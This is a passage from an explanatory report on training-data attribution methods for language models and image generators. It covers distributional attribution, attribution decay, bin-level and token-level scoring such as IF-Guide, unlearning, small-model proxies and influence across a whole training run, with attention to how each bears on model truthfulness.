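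An average over runs can also hide an effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues propose predicting how the data change the whole distribution of outcomes across runs in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). Suppose that without a certain page, every run gives the true answer a probability of 0.6. With the page, half the runs give it 0.9 and half give it 0.3. The average effect is zero, but whether the released model usually answers correctly now depends on which run produced it. They found examples that greatly changed the distribution without necessarily moving its mean. They also derived influence functions from this approach without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis, but a tiny effect is still hard to tell from noise.

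A method that is accurate for one training run may be much less accurate for another. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC, which computes exact slopes, to small models as they learned mathematical skills. Over a full run with an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers grew too large for the computer to handle. After the researchers limited the size of these numbers, MAGIC barely predicted the results of retraining, with linear datamodeling scores of 0.17 to 0.22. Over 100-step windows with a 152-million-parameter model, the linear datamodeling scores were 0.86 to 0.99.

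Rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over when the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer. The rank correlation between runs was at most 0.09, even though the blocks were identical. Patterns across families of text, such as worked examples, did recur. A developer can use scores from an existing model's own training to explain that model, but rankings of single documents are a poor basis for choosing data for the next one.

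### When single sources stop mattering

A larger dataset may also make each source matter less. Zheng Dai and David Gifford call this attribution decay in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026). They studied image generators, building each one from many components trained on different parts of the data. To find out what a generator would have produced without a particular training image, they switched off every component trained on that image instead of retraining.

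MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) studied 24 image generators trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, it measured the distance between the original and the most different version that any single removal from the training set produced. This distance shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. With large training sets, removing any one image, or everything by one artist, often had almost no effect on the result.

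The unusual design of the generators doesn't seem to explain this, because the decay also appeared when Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale. It persisted even when they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size. If text behaves the same way, removing 1% of a huge corpus could reveal less than removing 1% of a small one.

MIT describes whether attribution decay extends to language models as an open question. There are good reasons to expect similar decay for common facts and popular myths, because other pages still supply the same content when one is removed, as in the earlier three-document example. Dai says in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) that an image generator trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* could still produce something like it from parodies and other traces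 of the painting. Rosser and Lee failed to filter out most assistant habits, which also suggests that few of those habits depend on a small set of examples.

Rare facts are different because a larger corpus may not repeat them. If only one page gives the chemist's birthday, the model's answer may still depend on that page, although the model may also fail to learn a date it sees only once. Distance between outputs is also a poor measure of truth. Changing the moon's diameter from 3,475 to 2,475 kilometres alters a single digit but makes the answer false. The image results are therefore a good reason to stop looking for a single source of a common belief, but only weak evidence against tracing rare facts.

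### Scoring groups of documents

Random errors mostly cancel in an average over thousands of documents. Matlin and colleagues used this to study OLMo 3 7B, after judging that the scores of single documents were too noisy to interpret. As Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* explains, they needed a model whose training data are public. Their method had four steps:

1. Sort the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, such as question-and-answer forums about social life.
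2. Sample up to 10,000 documents from each bin.
3. Score each document with TrackStar against four multiple-choice tests.
4. Average the scores in each bin, then put the four tests on a common scale.

SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two tests are parts of an exam called MMLU and cover factual knowledge, one of social science and the other of science and technology. Technical documentation had the highest score of any format on every test except SocialIQA, where customer-support pages came first. The pattern of scores for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with the patterns for the other tests, which correlated with one another at 0.53 or more.

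News articles had negative average scores on all four tests. The scores measure whether training on a document would make the right exam answers more likely, so they don't show that news is unreliable. Documentation may resemble exam answers more closely than news does.

Taking equal samples from each bin also affects what the scores mean. The sample included nearly a third of the 34,000 customer-support pages about literature, but only about one in 4,400 academic pages about science and technology. Customer-support pages about literature had the highest average score for SocialIQA, but when Matlin and colleagues weighted each bin by how much text it contained, technical and tutorial pages contributed most. The average effect per page is useful to a developer choosing which pages to add, while the weighted total is useful for explaining the existing model.

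Retraining the model without each group would have taken far too much computation, so Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by unlearning, which means training the model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they compared unlearning the 200 highest-scoring documents with unlearning random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the high-scoring documents clearly reduced SocialIQA accuracy more. The evidence for a larger drop was weak for science and technology knowledge, and there was no significant difference for social-science knowledge. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents did slightly more damage.

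The method got little support on the two tests closest to factuality. This may be because the researchers scored documents against the instruction-tuned model's answers but applied unlearning to the base model. The topic with the highest-scoring bin was also a poor choice for unlearning on both knowledge tests. Unlearning the top documents regardless of topic focused the damage more effectively on the intended test.

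Unlearning can also be used as the attribution method. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* unlearns a whole dataset and measures how the model's performance on a test changes. In a faster version, the developer makes the model unlearn the test and checks which training datasets it now predicts less well. This takes one unlearning run however many datasets there are, but the results depend more on settings such as batch size.

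Unlearning a document isn't the same as never having trained on it. Matlin and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a model can recover suppressed behaviour after training on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage nearby knowledge. They recommend using unlearning only to choose candidate documents, then retraining or continuing pretraining.

Grouping documents can also hide the ones that matter for truthfulness. Suppose a bin of health articles contains 9,900 pages that each raise a factual score by 0.01 units and 100 pages that repeat a myth and each lower it by 0.99. The bin's average effect is zero, even though deleting the 100 pages would raise the score. Grouping by topic and format puts reliable and unreliable pages together whenever they look alike. Grouping by publisher would probably work better for this purpose.

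### Scoring tokens within documents

A single document can have the same problem. Suppose 990 of its tokens each raise the score by 0.001, and the other ten, which together state a falsehood, each lower it by 0.05. The document's total is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so it counts as helpful. Because the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, an influence function can score each token separately.

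Coalson and colleagues turned to token scores after removing whole documents had done little to reduce toxic language. Their method, IF-Guide, works as follows:

1. Calculate the average gradient for toxic text and subtract the average for harmless text, so that common words largely cancel.
2. Use this difference as the target, and score every token in the training data.
3. Rank documents by how many tokens they have in the top 1% and how high those tokens score.
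4. Starting with the highest-ranked documents, select the high-scoring tokens and their neighbours until they make up 2% of the data.
5. Train a new model that gets the usual reward for predicting other tokens and a penalty for predicting the selected ones.

The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The toxicity column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

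| Training method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Remove documents that a classifier rates as toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

Token scores account for only part of this drop, because Coalson and colleagues also changed the target and replaced deletion with a penalty. In preliminary tests, selecting the highest-scoring tokens without the ranking step was ineffective. The two filters in the table only deleted documents and might have done better with the same penalty. IF-Guide also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

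Applying the penalty to already-trained models raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and still reduced toxicity by a factor of three to eight. That could make the approach more practical for reducing false statements, if a developer had a reliable set of true and false answers to use as the target.

### Small models as stand-ins

Scoring with a small model saves the most computation, but the results are useful only if data affect small and large models in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by training models of different sizes on ten collections of text and checking whether the collections that produced a low loss in a small model also did so in a model with 760 million parameters.

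The small models' results generally matched the large model's well, even for a 57-million-parameter model trained with 175 times less computation. On some tests, small models predicted how the large model's loss would change even though their own answers were no better than guesses. The match was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and the smallest models, trained with 370 times less computation, predicted the large model's results on those tests poorly. TriviaQA is the closest of the six tests to factual recall, so small models were less reliable on the kind of test more relevant to truthfulness.

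Choosing individual passages was harder than comparing whole collections. When Khaddaj and colleagues used DsDm to choose training data for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink when the small model's training computation fell to about a quarter of the large model's. The data selected using each small model they tried was still better than randomly selected data.

They tested the attribution scores themselves only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using a model 1,000 times smaller reduced the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. But the large model's scores were already poor, so this shows only that a small model can do nearly as well as a large one when the method is unreliable. A more accurate method might depend more on model size.

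In the IF-Guide experiments, tokens selected by a 160-million-parameter model worked about as well for models of up to a billion parameters. Models of every size probably process toxic words in much the same way, but this may not be true of popular myths, since the larger models in the original TruthfulQA tests repeated more of them. If a small model hasn't learned a myth, measurements made with it could miss the pages that teach the myth to a larger model. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages shared fewer words with the question in larger models, so a small model may rank the wrong passages highly.

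### Influence over a whole training run

Scores from a finished model can miss documents that mattered earlier. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure how far each training step moves the model towards its final parameters θ*:

contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

If a model has one parameter that ends at 3, a step from 1 to 1.5 contributes 2² − 1.5² = 1.75, the reduction in the parameter's squared distance from its final value. A step that moves the parameter farther from 3 has a negative contribution. The method divides each step's contribution among the passages in the batch and uses saved copies of the model to avoid recalculating every step.

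Nishida and colleagues applied it to 18 training runs with public checkpoints. Literature pushed the models towards their final parameters more strongly early in training, and science and technology text did so more strongly later. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. The share of passages that pushed the model away from its final parameters stayed at about 1% or less for most of the first 70,000 steps and rose to 8% to 10% near the end.

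The approximation was least accurate early in training. In a 70-million-parameter model, its correlation with the exact contributions was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 0.95 after step 100,000. The approximation also assumes plain gradient descent, although these models were trained with a more complicated optimizer.

The measure doesn't depend on any test, which makes it easy to compare stages of training, but it can't identify truthful data. If the final model repeats a myth, the pages it learned the myth from count as progress. A correction whose effect was lost later in training could count as a step backwards.

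### Does past influence show future value?

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues argue that a document's past influence doesn't show how useful it would be later in training. Its usefulness depends on what the model already knows, what else is in the mixture and how much training remains. The page that taught a model a chemist's birthday may have had a large effect, but another copy would add little. An advanced chemistry article might have had no effect at first but become useful once the model had learned the vocabulary. Giving more weight to documents that were influential in the past would be the wrong choice in both cases.

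To find out whether attribution can instead reveal general properties of useful text, they outline a test:

1. Run attribution on one collection, such as ten billion tokens of web text, and work out what the useful documents have in common.
2. Turn that property into a selection rule.
3. Use the rule to choose training data from a separate collection of 20 billion tokens.
4. Compare the resulting model with models whose data came from simpler methods, such as quality classifiers or filters based on perplexity.
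5. Give every method the same total budget, including the computation that went into discovering the rule.

The test questions should differ in format from those used for attribution, and the researchers should decide in advance how much loss in safety or other abilities they will accept. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if rules found through attribution don't beat classifiers or perplexity filters under these conditions. They haven't run the test. They note that IF-Guide doesn't answer the question, because its experiments across model sizes used the same selected tokens in the same data.

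Counting the compute used for discovery makes a big difference. At the ideal rate used earlier, training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 GPU-hours. Scoring ten billion tokens with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model would take another 75. A simpler method that skipped the scoring could use all 158 GPU-hours to train on about 38 billion tokens. The OLMo 3 study used 20,000 GPU-hours on gradients, enough for about 240 of the 20-billion-token training runs. A rule that works for many later models could still be worth the compute, because the developer would have to discover it only once. To be worth it for truthfulness, the rule would also have to beat a list of trusted publishers, which takes almost no compute to apply.
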